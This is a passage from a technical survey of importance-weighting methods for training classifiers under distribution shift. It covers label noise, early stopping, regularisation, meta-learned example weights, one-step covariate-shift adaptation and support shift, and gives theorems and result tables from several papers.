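In practice, many estimated weights for wrongly labelled examples are small but not zero, so a network could in theory still memorise those labels, only later. When the network gets an example badly wrong, the example's effect on the parameters is roughly proportional to its weight. With a weight of 0.01, 400 passes have about the same direct effect as four passes at full weight. A loss-based weight also stays low until the network memorises the label, because the loss stays high. Under label shift, weights that depend on the loss work against the correction, because rare images lose their extra weight as the network fits them.

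One theorem by Zhai and colleagues, for linear models with squared loss, has no explicit condition on the weights but requires the training loss to go to zero on all examples, including any with wrong labels. The networks of Fang and colleagues did not meet this requirement, since their predictions for mislabelled training images mostly matched the true labels.

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that weights can reach exactly zero in a related method, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small clean set. They too point out that Zhai and colleagues assume positive limits. Their theorem is for wide networks with squared loss, and it assumes that the network treats images of the same class as similar and images of different classes as dissimilar. Training then goes through three phases:

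1. The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1, and those of wrongly labelled ones fall to 0.
2. The weights stay there while the network learns the clean set.
3. Once the loss on the clean set is close to zero, it no longer gives a reliable signal for the weights, and wrongly labelled examples can regain some weight.

In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of wrongly labeled examples drifted slightly above zero late in training. So even under label noise, the benefit of weighting may disappear if training continues indefinitely.

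### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied why the weights help at that stage, using four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights, all three distinctions improved together, by about step 70.

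The same pattern can be derived in a simplified model with squared loss. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or ten times as long when R = 100. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency (a milder version of the full correction), it takes at most 1.41 times as long, whatever R is. The model reaches the same end point with or without weights.

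Unweighted training therefore also learns the rare classes, but later. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction error on unevenly distributed data. Weighting controls the error more directly, but training long enough without weights can sometimes compensate for the imbalance.

Early stopping is difficult because choosing the stopping point requires data that reflect the test distribution, and rare classes may need more training than common ones. Zhai and colleagues note that in benchmarks of real distribution shifts, reweighting methods mostly failed to beat unweighted training even with early stopping.

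### Regularisation

An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing, which keeps the boundary away from the maximum-margin solution. In the two-point example, with the same importance weights, a penalty that holds *a* at 2 leaves the boundary at −0.36, while a weaker one that lets *a* reach 10 leaves it at −0.10. Byrd and Lipton were bothered that the size of the correction, which the importance weights are supposed to determine, also depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with the shift.

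A weak regularisation penalty doesn't make the weights matter either. Zhai and colleagues proved for wide networks with squared loss that if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unweighted, unregularised training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. The penalty has to be strong enough that the network fits its training data noticeably worse. Xu and colleagues caution that restoring the effect of the weights may not improve test accuracy, because the penalty also changes the margins.

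### A different loss

Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading influence to the cross-entropy loss rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin m grows, so the effect of a fixed weight soon becomes negligible. They replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls like 1/mᵅ, where α is a positive constant. The weights then have a permanent effect, at least for linear classifiers.

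In the two-point example with α = 1, gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises

(5/9)/(a − b) + 5/(a + b)

for a fixed value of a² + b². The solution gives the B a margin 2.08 times that of the A, where 2.08 is the cube root of 9, and the boundary stays at −0.35 however long training lasts. To make the margin nine times as large, we would need a weight ratio of 9³, or 729.

The main theorem also involves a cube. It concerns two clusters of points in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. One cluster is rare in training, but the two are equally common in testing. If the clusters are far enough apart and the weight of the rare class is close to the cube of the imbalance, the test error goes to zero as the data grow. The maximum-margin classifier, however, gets at least one in eight test examples wrong when the imbalance is severe. The density ratio therefore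 does not give the best weights in this setting, even if one knows it exactly.

Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on two image tasks. One was cats against dogs with ten times as many cats in training. The other was hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where some combinations of hair colour and gender were rare in training. The test sets were balanced. "Stronger" weights are the true weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for hair colour, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

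| Loss | Weights | Training | Cats and dogs | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | to the end | 60.5 | 79.6 |
| Cross-entropy | true | to the end | 57.8 | 79.3 |
| Cross-entropy | true | stopped early | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| Slower tail | none | to the end | 56.4 | 78.5 |
| Slower tail | true | to the end | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Slower tail | stronger | to the end | 63.0 | 82.7 |
| Slower tail | stronger | stopped early | 63.5 | 85.9 |

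After full training, the true weights didn't help with cross-entropy, but they did with the slower-tailed loss, where stronger weights helped more. Stopping early with ordinary cross-entropy did about as well as full training with the slower-tailed loss on cats and dogs, and better on hair colour, so most of the practical benefit seems to come from not training for too long.

Tuning α and the strength of the weights raised the new loss's accuracy to 67.3% on cats and dogs. A rival method, which adds a constant to the score of each class during training, reached 66.9%. This is surprisingly good because, for confident predictions, adding constants is equivalent to weighting the classes (by about 1,000 to 1 in the best setting), so it should lose its effect in the limit too. The networks had fitted all their training data, but they were evidently still far from the limit. The best result, 69.3%,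 came from a method that also multiplies the scores by class-dependent factors, which does change the limit. It needed careful tuning, and scored only 58.6% with settings in the range its inventors had suggested.

Discarding images from the common groups is a cruder alternative. On the hair-colour task it gave 72.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 43.1% for cross-entropy with or without weights and 53.3% for the tuned new loss. On cats and dogs it gave only 58.5%, probably because it discarded 90% of the cat images.

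### Fine-tuned models

Many people now start from a large pretrained network and retrain only its last layer on a small data set. A linear layer often can't separate such data perfectly, and then the weights have a lasting effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out which weights make the error equal in both classes. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. For bell-shaped classes, squared loss and the proportions of the 90/10 task, the rare class needs a relative weight of

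9 + 8δ / (0.2 − δ)

With 50 examples per feature, the weight that equalises the errors is 9.9, close to the usual class ratio of 9. With ten examples per feature it is 17, and with five or fewer no weight is large enough.

They tried this on networks fine-tuned to tell trucks from aeroplanes, with 91% trucks. About two directions in the feature space carried nearly all the variation, so they used 2 as the number of features. When they retrained on 20 images, the larger weight gave a more balanced classifier than the class ratio did. However, a sample of that size contains only one or two aeroplanes, and results varied a lot between samples.

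For language models, *PriFT* (2026) compares weights from a fixed pretrained model with weights that change as the model trains. The weights apply to tokens, the words or word fragments that the model learns to predict, and are not density ratios. When LLaMA-2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 medical examples, the fixed weights kept it closer to its original behaviour. Taking the weights from a moving average of the model generally worked better the more slowly the average changed, but never as well as taking them from the pretrained model.

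## What other ways are there to learn the weights and the classifier?

The weights and the classifier depend on each other, so dynamic importance weighting alternates in small steps between estimating the density ratio and training the classifier. Other methods avoid the density ratio, learn the weights and the classifier through a single objective, take the features from a network that isn't trained to predict the classes, or start from known ratios and adjust them.

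### Weights from gradients

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, define the best weights as those that give the trained classifier the lowest loss on a small, clean validation set. Taken literally, this would mean training a new network for every candidate set of weights. They approximate it by looking only one step ahead in each mini-batch:

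1. Give every training example in the batch a weight of zero, and write the parameters after one trial step as a function of these weights.
2. Differentiate the validation loss after the trial step with respect to each weight.
3. Give an example a positive weight if raising its weight would lower the validation loss, in proportion to how fast it would. All other examples keep a weight of zero.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and take the real step with them.

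The derivative in step 2 turns out to be an inner product of gradients, so

weight of example i ∝ max(0, gᵢ · g_val)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and g_val is the mean gradient over the validation batch. If the product is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on example i also lowers the validation loss. A bird labelled "cat" tends to pull the parameters in the opposite direction from correctly labelled birds, and then gets no weight.

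This approach does not estimate a density ratio, so it does not need good features for that estimate. The weights still depend on the classifier, but they only have to be correct for its next training step.

The one-parameter classifier from the 90/10 task shows how this method differs from matching losses, which gave the wrong gradient at the best setting, b = 0. (This calculation is not in the paper.) At b = 1, the gradient is −0.269 on an A, 0.731 on a B and 0.231 on a balanced validation set, so the B's get all the weight and b moves down. When b is below zero, the A's get all the weight and b moves up. At b = 0 the validation gradient is zero, so all the weights are zero and b does not change. The method finds the right setting even though its weights are never close to the true values, 5/9 and 5. Near b = 0, however, the rescaled weights still produce a gradient of about 0.5 in either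 direction, so b will keep jumping around zero unless the learning rate shrinks.

Training takes about three times as long as usual, because each step needs extra passes through the network and a derivative of a derivative.

#### How much it gained

Ren and colleagues tested two kinds of label noise on the CIFAR sets, each affecting 40% of labels. In the uniform noise test, the wrong labels were spread over all classes, and there were 1,000 clean validation images. In the background noise test, all the wrong labels were for a single "background" class, and there were ten clean validation images per class. The figures are accuracies in percent. "Fine-tuned" means that training continued on the clean validation images alone.

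| Method | Uniform, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| No weights, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| No weights, stopped early, fine-tuned | not reported | not reported | 85.2 | 55.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

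With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, random weights came within a point of learned weights, as they sometimes did in later experiments by Fang and colleagues. Background noise is the better test, because random weights helped much less on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100. But stopping early and then fine-tuning on the same clean images, without any weights, came within 1.5 points of learned weights on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100.

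In the class-imbalance experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, with up to 200 times as many 9s in training and a balanced validation set of ten images. With learned weights, the error rate rose by only about 2% at 200 to 1. Weighting each example by the inverse frequency of its class did far worse, although those are the true weights (up to a constant factor) if the test classes are equally common. The learned weights may do better because they are often exactly zero, and the theorems on why the effect of weights fades in large networks cover only weights that stay positive.

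#### A function from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) also uses a clean validation set, but it learns a function instead of a separate weight for each example. As *CMW-Net* (2022) describes it, a small network takes an example's training loss and outputs the example's weight. The method chooses this network's parameters so that the classifier trained with those weights has a low loss on the validation set, which also has balanced classes. Ghosh and Lan ran this method with noisy validation images without losing accuracy.

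Methods for label noise give more weight to examples with low losses, while methods for class imbalance often give more weight to examples with high losses. Ren and colleagues complain about having to choose between these rules. Learning the weighting function removes that choice, because the weight network can learn either rule from the validation set. If the data are both noisy and imbalanced, however, a rare image and a mislabelled one can have the same loss, and any function of the loss alone gives them the same weight. *CMW-Net* makes the function depend on the class as well.

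#### Do these methods overfit the validation set?

The theory of Ren and colleagues does not rule out overfitting to the validation set. They prove that the validation loss never rises and its gradient goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every step uses the whole validation set. This guarantee is stronger than the one for accelerated dynamic importance weighting, because the validation loss stays the same function while the weights change. But a large network can drive that loss to zero by memorising the few images it is computed on, and training on the 1,000 clean images alone gave only 46.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

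The defence is that the validation set only selects among the training examples, thousands of which must have gradients pointing in a similar direction to its own, and never trains the network directly. The clean images are also in the training data, which weakens this defence a little. In the background-noise test on CIFAR-10, cutting the validation set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about 2%, and using more than 100 images brought no further gain. The fine-tuned baselines lost much more accuracy with 15 images and caught up only at around 1,000. Ren and colleagues conclude that the validation set works more like a regulariser than like training data. They also found no need to stop training early.

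That is good evidence, but it comes from an easy case. If 40% of the images in every other class get the background label, 46% of all images have that label, and it is wrong for nearly four in five of them. A small number of clean images is enough to reveal this, but subtler shifts may need more.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose three phases of training the previous section described, attribute the problem to a different cause. In their formula, the signal that changes an example's weight is the example's error times the errors on the clean images, with each clean image's error multiplied by its similarity to the example. This signal vanishes once the network fits the clean images, which explains the third phase. Ren and colleagues' rescaling could make this worse, because it scales the weights up to sum to 1 however weak the signal is. Zhang and colleagues also report marked overfitting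 by *Meta-Weight-Net* in their tests, though there they mean overfitting to the wrong labels.

Their replacement uses neither the trial step nor the errors. It compares the last hidden-layer outputs of each training image with those of 2,000 clean images. A training image's weight should rise with its similarity to clean images that share its label and fall with its similarity to the others. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) This signal doesn't vanish once the classifier fits the clean images, and computing it takes only a matrix product.

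On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels changed to a related class, it reached 73.2% accuracy, against 42.7% without weights and 61.7% for the best competing method. Its gains were smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs whose wrong labels arose naturally, where it reached 74.2%, against 68.9% for ordinary training and 73.3% for the best competing method.

### One objective for both

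In *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020) keep the density ratio but estimate it together with the classifier. (This is a different Zhang.) They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, with limited data, one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one. Here, estimating the ratio is the more general problem.

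Let w be the true weight, g any function of the input that might serve as a weight, and m an upper limit on the loss. Under covariate shift,

½ · (test risk)² ≤ (mean of g · loss)² + m² · (mean of (g − w)²)

where both means are over the training distribution. To prove it, split the test risk, which is the mean of w · loss, into the mean of g · loss and the mean of (w − g) · loss. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the second square by m² times the mean of (g − w)².

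The first term is the square of the weighted training risk. The second is the objective of least-squares importance fitting, so one can estimate it, up to a constant, from training inputs and unlabelled test inputs. The algorithm alternates between updating g to lower the sum with the classifier fixed and training the classifier on the weighted loss with g fixed.

For classification the bounded loss is the error rate, with m = 1, and the optimiser uses a smooth loss that is never smaller. (The cross-entropy they use for networks doesn't quite qualify. A wrong prediction that gives the right label a probability of 45% has a loss of 0.8. Dividing the loss by ln 2 repairs this.)

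The two-step procedure minimises the second term alone to estimate the weights, then minimises the first term with g fixed to train the classifier. This doesn't generally minimise the sum, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the procedure suboptimal.

#### Suboptimal for the bound, not for the test risk

Being suboptimal for the bound matters less than it sounds. For a given classifier, setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best g when data are unlimited:

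g(x) = w(x) − (weighted risk) · (mean loss at x) / m²

So the jointly optimal weights are too low wherever the classifier does badly. The bound itself becomes

(test risk)² / (1 + mean of (mean loss at x)² / m²)

and the denominator grows with the training loss. (Neither formula is in the paper.) Take the cats and dogs again, with 80% of the training photographs from the day and 80% of the test photographs from the night. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of day images and 40% of night images has a test error of 33.0% and a bound of 0.105. One that is wrong on 40% by day and 33% at night has a test error of 34.4%, but a lower bound of 0.103. With the true weights in place of g, the first term would simply be the square of the test risk and would rank the two correctly.

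With unlimited data, then, the two-step procedure has the better target. Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that the one-step method's test risk approaches at most √2 times the best achievable value (measured with the smooth loss), and this factor does not shrink with more data. The one-step method can therefore do better only when samples are small or the ratios are badly estimated.

#### Rotated images

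In their main experiment with neural networks, Zhang and colleagues rotated images from Fashion-MNIST and from Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. At the strongest of three shift levels, the average rotation was 45° in training and 135° in testing. The classifier and the weight function were separate five-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues first trained the weight network to distinguish training images from test images, then froze its first two layers. The weight network didn't use the classifier's features, so the circular dependency described by Fang and colleagues doesn't arise. The weights depend on the classifier only through the bound.

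| Data and shift | No weights | Two-step, flattened | Two-step, relative | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, mildest | 81.7 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, strongest | 60.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, mildest | 77.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, strongest | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 62.7 |

These are accuracies in percent. They show weighting working on images under covariate shift, which the papers on dynamic importance weighting don't test. We can't tell how much of the 2.5-point gain came from joint training, because the one-step method aimed at the full density ratio and neither two-step baseline did. At the strongest shift, an image rotated by 135° has a true weight of 81. The flattened baseline used the square root, 9, and the relative density ratio in the other baseline can't exceed 2.

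The networks were also small, and each training image had an unlabelled test counterpart. Zhang and colleagues doubt the method would still be useful for extremely deep networks, because importance weighting helps only when the model is misspecified.

### Features from an invertible network

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, satisfy the invertibility condition by computing features with a normalising flow, which is invertible. The density ratio of the features therefore equals that of the inputs, as in Fang and colleagues' Theorem 1. They train the flow on the pooled training and test inputs so that the mixture becomes a standard normal distribution in feature space. They then estimate the ratio from the features with kernel mean matching, KLIEP or a classifier that separates training from test inputs. The flow needs no class labels and no trained label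 classifier, so the weights do not depend on the classifier being trained.

The aim is to help with distributions that lie far apart. Take two normal distributions with means 4 and −4 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of their ratio is 8x, which logistic regression can represent exactly. But with 1,000 samples from each, about 94% of the time all the samples from the first are positive and all those from the second are negative. The fitted slope then grows without limit during training. Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

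A flow can't fully solve this problem. In one dimension, a continuous invertible map either preserves or reverses the order of the points, so separated samples stay separated and the slope still diverges. An invertible map also can't increase the effective sample size, which depends only on the ratio. But a flow does change the geometry, which can make the ratio easier for a particular estimator to fit.

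That did help in a two-dimensional test with means at (0, 0) and (3, 3), where a flow trained in advance gave the most accurate ratios. Invertibility alone is evidently not enough. When Choi and colleagues trained an invertible network only to tell the two samples apart, the features kept roughly the shape of the original data and the ratios were poor.

A flow's features must have as many dimensions as its input, which is a serious problem for images. If a flow fit colour images of 32 by 32 pixels perfectly, the features would follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. As the first section showed, nearly all pairs of points in such a distribution are about equally far apart, so kernel mean matching would have little information for setting the weights. One also has to train a generative model of all the data just to get the weights.

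Choi and colleagues report that ratios computed from flow features gave better results in several tasks than ratios computed from raw inputs. They used the flow-based ratios to steer a generator of handwritten digits towards a target distribution, and to reweight synthetic examples for a classifier on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Both tasks use simple greyscale images, so it remains open whether flow features would help a deep classifier of photographs.

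### Weights that allow for sampling error

The density ratio may not be the best weight even when it is known exactly. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) studies data that fall into known groups, where only the groups' shares change between training and test. The true weight of a group is its test share divided by its training share, so it does not have to be estimated. But large weights on small groups increase the variance.

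They work out the best compromise for a linear regression with d input features and two groups that differ only in their average outcome. Instead of weighting a group up to its test share q, one should weight it up to

(q + ηp) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n · D² · p(1 − p))

Here p is the group's training share, n the number of training examples, σ² the noise variance and D the difference between the groups' averages. With the proportions of the 90/10 task, 50 features, 1,000 examples and σ² = D = 1, η is 0.57. The best target share for B is then 36% instead of 50%, so its weight is 3.6 instead of 5. With 10,000 examples, the weight rises to 4.8. If the groups don't differ (D = 0), the formula gives equal weights, which agrees with Shimodaira's result for correctly specified models.

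This method flattens the weights and gives a reason for how much to flatten them. In contrast, Wang and colleagues and Stromberg and colleagues found that rare classes can need weights larger than the density ratio. The formula assumes many more examples than features, while their results concern models with nearly as many features as examples, or more.

For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues find the group weights numerically. They hold out part of the training data, weight its loss by the true ratios, and adjust the group weights to minimize this loss for a classifier trained with them. Ren and colleagues differentiate through a single trial step, whereas Holstege and colleagues train the classifier fully for each set of weights and differentiate through the solution. Each of their tasks has only four groups, so there are very few weights to overfit.

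The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land, yet these make up a quarter of the weighted risk. Optimising the weights raised average accuracy over the groups from 90.9% to 92.0%, and accuracy in the worst group from 82.6% to 85.4%. On MultiNLI, a task about pairs of sentences, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 72.1% to 76.1%.

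Holstege and colleagues applied the procedure to five existing methods on three data sets. It improved the measure it was optimising in 12 of the 15 cases, at the 10% significance level. The worst failure was on CelebA, where it lowered one method's worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points. As the amount of CelebA data was reduced, the benefit to ordinary group weighting grew at first but shrank at 5% of the original size, probably because the held-out set had become small enough to overfit.

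### Frozen encoders

Holstege and colleagues retrain only the last layer, mainly to save computation. They fine-tune a pretrained network without importance weights, freeze it, and train a logistic regression on its outputs with a penalty strong enough for the weights to matter. Each update of the weights requires refitting the classifier and inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is easy for one layer but takes a great deal of computation for a whole deep network.

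Freezing the encoder also removes a weakness of static importance weighting. The final classifier reads the same features that the weights are computed from, so the weights only need to be correct for those features and the labels. An encoder pretrained on other data can't have learned from the wrong labels.

Two problems remain. First, estimating weights for features and labels together requires labelled test examples, and with only unlabelled ones, a frozen encoder that ignores the ring on the mushroom's stalk fails just as the classifier's own features did. Second, the encoder limits how good the classifier can get, as Nodet and colleagues showed on CIFAR-100.

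### Choosing between them

| Approach | Data needed besides the training set | Extra computation | What the weights aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from gradients | a small labelled validation set | about three times the training time | a lower validation loss after the next step |
| One-step method | many unlabelled test inputs | a second network, trained in turn with the classifier | a low bound on the test risk |
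| Flow features | samples of both distributions | a generative model, trained once | the density ratio |
| Optimised group weights | group labels and the groups' test shares | many refits of the last layer | the lowest test risk from a finite sample |

The choice usually depends on the data. The one-step method assumes covariate shift, and optimised group weights assume that only the groups' shares change. If the kind of shift is unknown and a few labelled test examples are available, weights from gradients are a direct alternative to dynamic importance weighting, which needs the same data and, in its original version, takes more time. Weights from gradients are specific to one network at one point in its training, so they cannot be used to train a second network or to estimate the test risk of a finished one, both of which require a density ratio.

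## What happens when test data include cases that training data lack?

Importance weighting can make training examples count for more, but it can't add missing ones. If a network has to recognise fish and its training photographs show only flatfish and aquarium fish, it learns nothing about sharks, however we weight those photographs.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, which Fang and colleagues published in 2023, distinguishes four relations between the training support and the test support. Handwritten digits can illustrate all four:

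| Relation | Training digits | Test digits | Weighted training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same support | 0–3 | 0–3 | equals the test risk |
| Training support wider | 0–9 | 0–3 | equals the test risk |
| Test support wider | 0–3 | 0–9 | too low |
| Partial overlap | 0–3 | 2–9 | too low |

The proof takes a few lines. The weighted training risk is the sum of p · (q/p) · loss over the training support. The p cancels, which leaves

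weighted training risk = sum of q · loss over the training support

test risk = sum of q · loss over the test support

For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. If the training support covers the test support, any extra training examples have q = 0, so the two sums are equal. Otherwise, the weighted risk leaves out q · loss for every test example outside the training support. The cross-entropy is never zero, so the weighted risk is too low for every classifier.

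Suppose a network trained on the digits 0 to 3 has a mean loss of 0.1 on them and 2.0 on the other six. If all ten digits are equally common in testing, the test risk is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.24, but the weighted risk is only 0.04. The true weights average 0.4, not 1. An estimator that forces them to average 1 would give a risk of 0.1, which still leaves out the loss on the missing digits.

### Four squares

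Underestimating the risk doesn't always harm the classifier. Fang and colleagues showed this with a two-by-two grid of equal squares. Each square contains points of one class, red or blue. The training data come only from the left-hand squares, with red above blue, while the test data come from all four. Each left-hand square has a density of 1/2 in training and 1/4 in testing, so every training point has a weight of 1/2. Equal weights don't change which classifier is best on the training data, so training with perfect importance weights gives the same result as training without them.

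If the right-hand squares are also red above blue, the horizontal boundary learned on the left is correct on the right too. If their colours are reversed, the grid is a checkerboard, and the same boundary misclassifies the whole right half. Its accuracy over the whole grid is then 50%, the same as guessing.

The experiment used 200 training points and four labelled validation points, one per square. Dynamic importance weighting did very well on the first grid but did worse on the checkerboard than training on the four validation points alone. The training points and their true weights are identical in the two grids, and only the two validation points on the right distinguish the grids. Importance weighting uses those points to estimate weights but never trains on them.

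### Generalised importance weighting

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to train on such points directly. Let c be the probability that a test example lies in the training support. Then

test risk = c × (mean loss on covered test examples) + (1 − c) × (mean loss on uncovered test examples)

The mean loss on the covered examples can be estimated from weighted training data, but the mean loss on the uncovered ones has to be estimated from validation examples. If c = 1, the method reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

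(The published formula multiplies c by the ordinary weighted risk, which already contains a factor of c. In the grid of squares, that would give the left half a share of 1/4 instead of 1/2. The algorithm avoids the mistake because it estimates the weights from covered validation examples only.)

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a network on the training data for a short time without weights (ten passes in the experiments).
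2. Compute its hidden-layer outputs for the training and validation images.
3. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This model learns from a single set of examples and scores new ones by how closely they resemble it.
4. Call validation images with high scores covered and the rest uncovered. The covered fraction is the estimate of c.
5. Continue training on the sum of two losses: c times the weighted training loss, with dynamic importance weights estimated from the covered validation images, and 1 − c times the plain loss on the uncovered ones.

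Any weighting method could do the weighting in step 5, so the accelerated version from 2026 should work there too.

#### The circular dependency returns

The split uses features from a classifier trained without weights and without the missing cases. This is the same dependency as in static importance weighting, and the algorithm never redoes the split after the classifier improves.

In the experiments this did no harm. The scores formed two separate peaks on all three data sets, and on MNIST the split put 8 of the 20 validation images in the covered set, which was the correct number. But the missing digits, colours and kinds of object were easy to tell from the training images. If mushrooms with a ring were missing from the training data, nothing in training would lead the first classifier to represent rings, and the split could easily put those mushrooms in the covered set.

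Treating uncovered images as covered does more harm than the reverse. Fang and colleagues moved randomly chosen validation images to the wrong side of the split, on MNIST with 20% label noise. Treating half of the uncovered images as covered lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 89.0%, while treating half of the covered images as uncovered lowered it only to 94.0%.

The split is also based on images without their labels, so it can't detect a test image that occurs in training only with a different label. Fang and colleagues consider this case very rare. It occurs in the experiments of Kumagai and colleagues, where labels are swapped, but their method needs no split because it trains directly on all its test examples.

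### How much it gained

Fang and colleagues used three image tasks:

- On MNIST, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with only the digits 0 to 3 in training. The test digits were 0 to 9, or 2 to 9 for partial overlap.
- On Color-MNIST, the task was to recognise all ten digits. They were red in training, and red, green or blue in testing.
- On CIFAR-20, the task was to sort the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, such as fish. The training data had two of the five classes in each group.

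The validation set had two images per digit on the MNIST tasks and ten per class on CIFAR-20. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Method | MNIST, test wider | MNIST, partial overlap | Color-MNIST | CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set only | 78.9 | 79.9 | 31.2 | 28.6 |
| Training set, then validation set | 88.3 | 86.3 | 80.4 | 42.8 |
| Weights from gradients | 82.0 | 77.8 | 38.4 | 56.2 |
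| Dynamic importance weighting | 80.5 | 75.1 | 39.5 | 55.8 |
| Feature alignment with labels | 94.4 | 88.8 | 80.1 | 60.9 |
| Generalised importance weighting | 95.2 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 59.7 |

CCSA, an existing method that uses labels to align features, pulls together the features of training and validation images of the same class and pushes different classes apart. It performed slightly better on CIFAR-20.

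The Color-MNIST column shows how completely weighting can fail. A third of the test digits are red. If dynamic importance weighting classified nearly all of those correctly, its 39.5% accuracy means it classified only about 9% of the green and blue digits correctly, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

With pure support shift and a wider test support, the true weights are all equal. The new method then amounts to training on the training set and the uncovered validation images together, suitably balanced. On MNIST, 12 uncovered images carry 60% of the total weight, or 5% each. With 20,000 training images, each of the 12 would count as much as 2,500 of those. This works surprisingly well, though Fang and colleagues warn that it may lead to overfitting. They didn't compare it with training on both sets together without a split, so we can't tell how much the split contributes.

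In further tests with label noise, where 40% of the training labels were wrong, generalised importance weighting scored 93.7% on MNIST, 90.1% on Color-MNIST and 45.5% on CIFAR-20. On the same datasets, feature alignment scored 89.8%, 80.3% and 40.7%, and dynamic importance weighting scored 79.0%, 39.0% and 43.2%.

When half of the classes were 100 times rarer in training, the new method scored 91.5%, 88.3% and 40.3%, against 84.5%, 79.7% and 36.6% for training on the two sets in turn. But these results don't test the split, because Fang and colleagues didn't use it here. They put all the validation images into both parts of the loss and set c to 0.5. If the weights are right for the covered digits and average 1, this gives the six missing MNIST digits 30% of the total weight instead of 60%. The method still did well, so the exact balance may matter less than having some direct training on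 the missing cases.

### Rare cases and the relative density ratio

A case can also be so rare in training that it might as well be missing. Suppose one kind of image makes up a millionth of the training distribution and a tenth of the test distribution. The training distribution covers these images, and each has a weight of 100,000. But a training set of 50,000 images will contain none of them 95% of the time, and if it does contain one, that image will have more than two thirds of the total weight. Johansson and colleagues therefore use a threshold instead of a yes-or-no condition. They call an input insufficiently covered if its training density is below some ε and its test density is at least as high as its training density.

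Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, limit such weights by comparing the test distribution with a mixture of the two distributions:

relative weight = q / (αq + (1 − α)p) = w / (αw + 1 − α)

Here w is the ordinary weight and α is between 0 and 1. However large w is, the relative weight can't exceed 1/α. The price is a bias towards the training distribution, because the formula lowers weights above 1 and raises weights below 1. In the 90/10 task, after rescaling the weights to average 1, the effect is:

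| α | Weights of A and B before rescaling | B's share of the weighted data | Estimated risk | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary weights) | 0.56 and 5 | 50% | 0.60 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 and 3.57 | 41% | 0.52 | 491 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 and 1.67 | 21% | 0.36 | 889 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 1 and 1 | 10% | 0.28 | 1,000 |

More data won't remove this bias. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* separates it from the random error of the weighted average, which does shrink with more data. A larger α reduces the random error but increases the bias.

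Raising the weights to a power makes a similar compromise, but it requires an estimate of the full ratio first. Yamada and colleagues estimate the relative weight directly, with a least-squares method much like uLSIF. They tested both on recognising what a new user of an iPod touch was doing, from labelled motion data of 20 other people and unlabelled data of the new user. The mean accuracies over 100 runs, in percent, were:

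| Task | No weights | Full weights | Power ½ | Relative, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Walking or cycling | 88.0 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

Relative weights were the only kind that never did worse than using no weights, but each example had just five features. In separate tests on finding outliers, a large α tended to work better when the data had more features.

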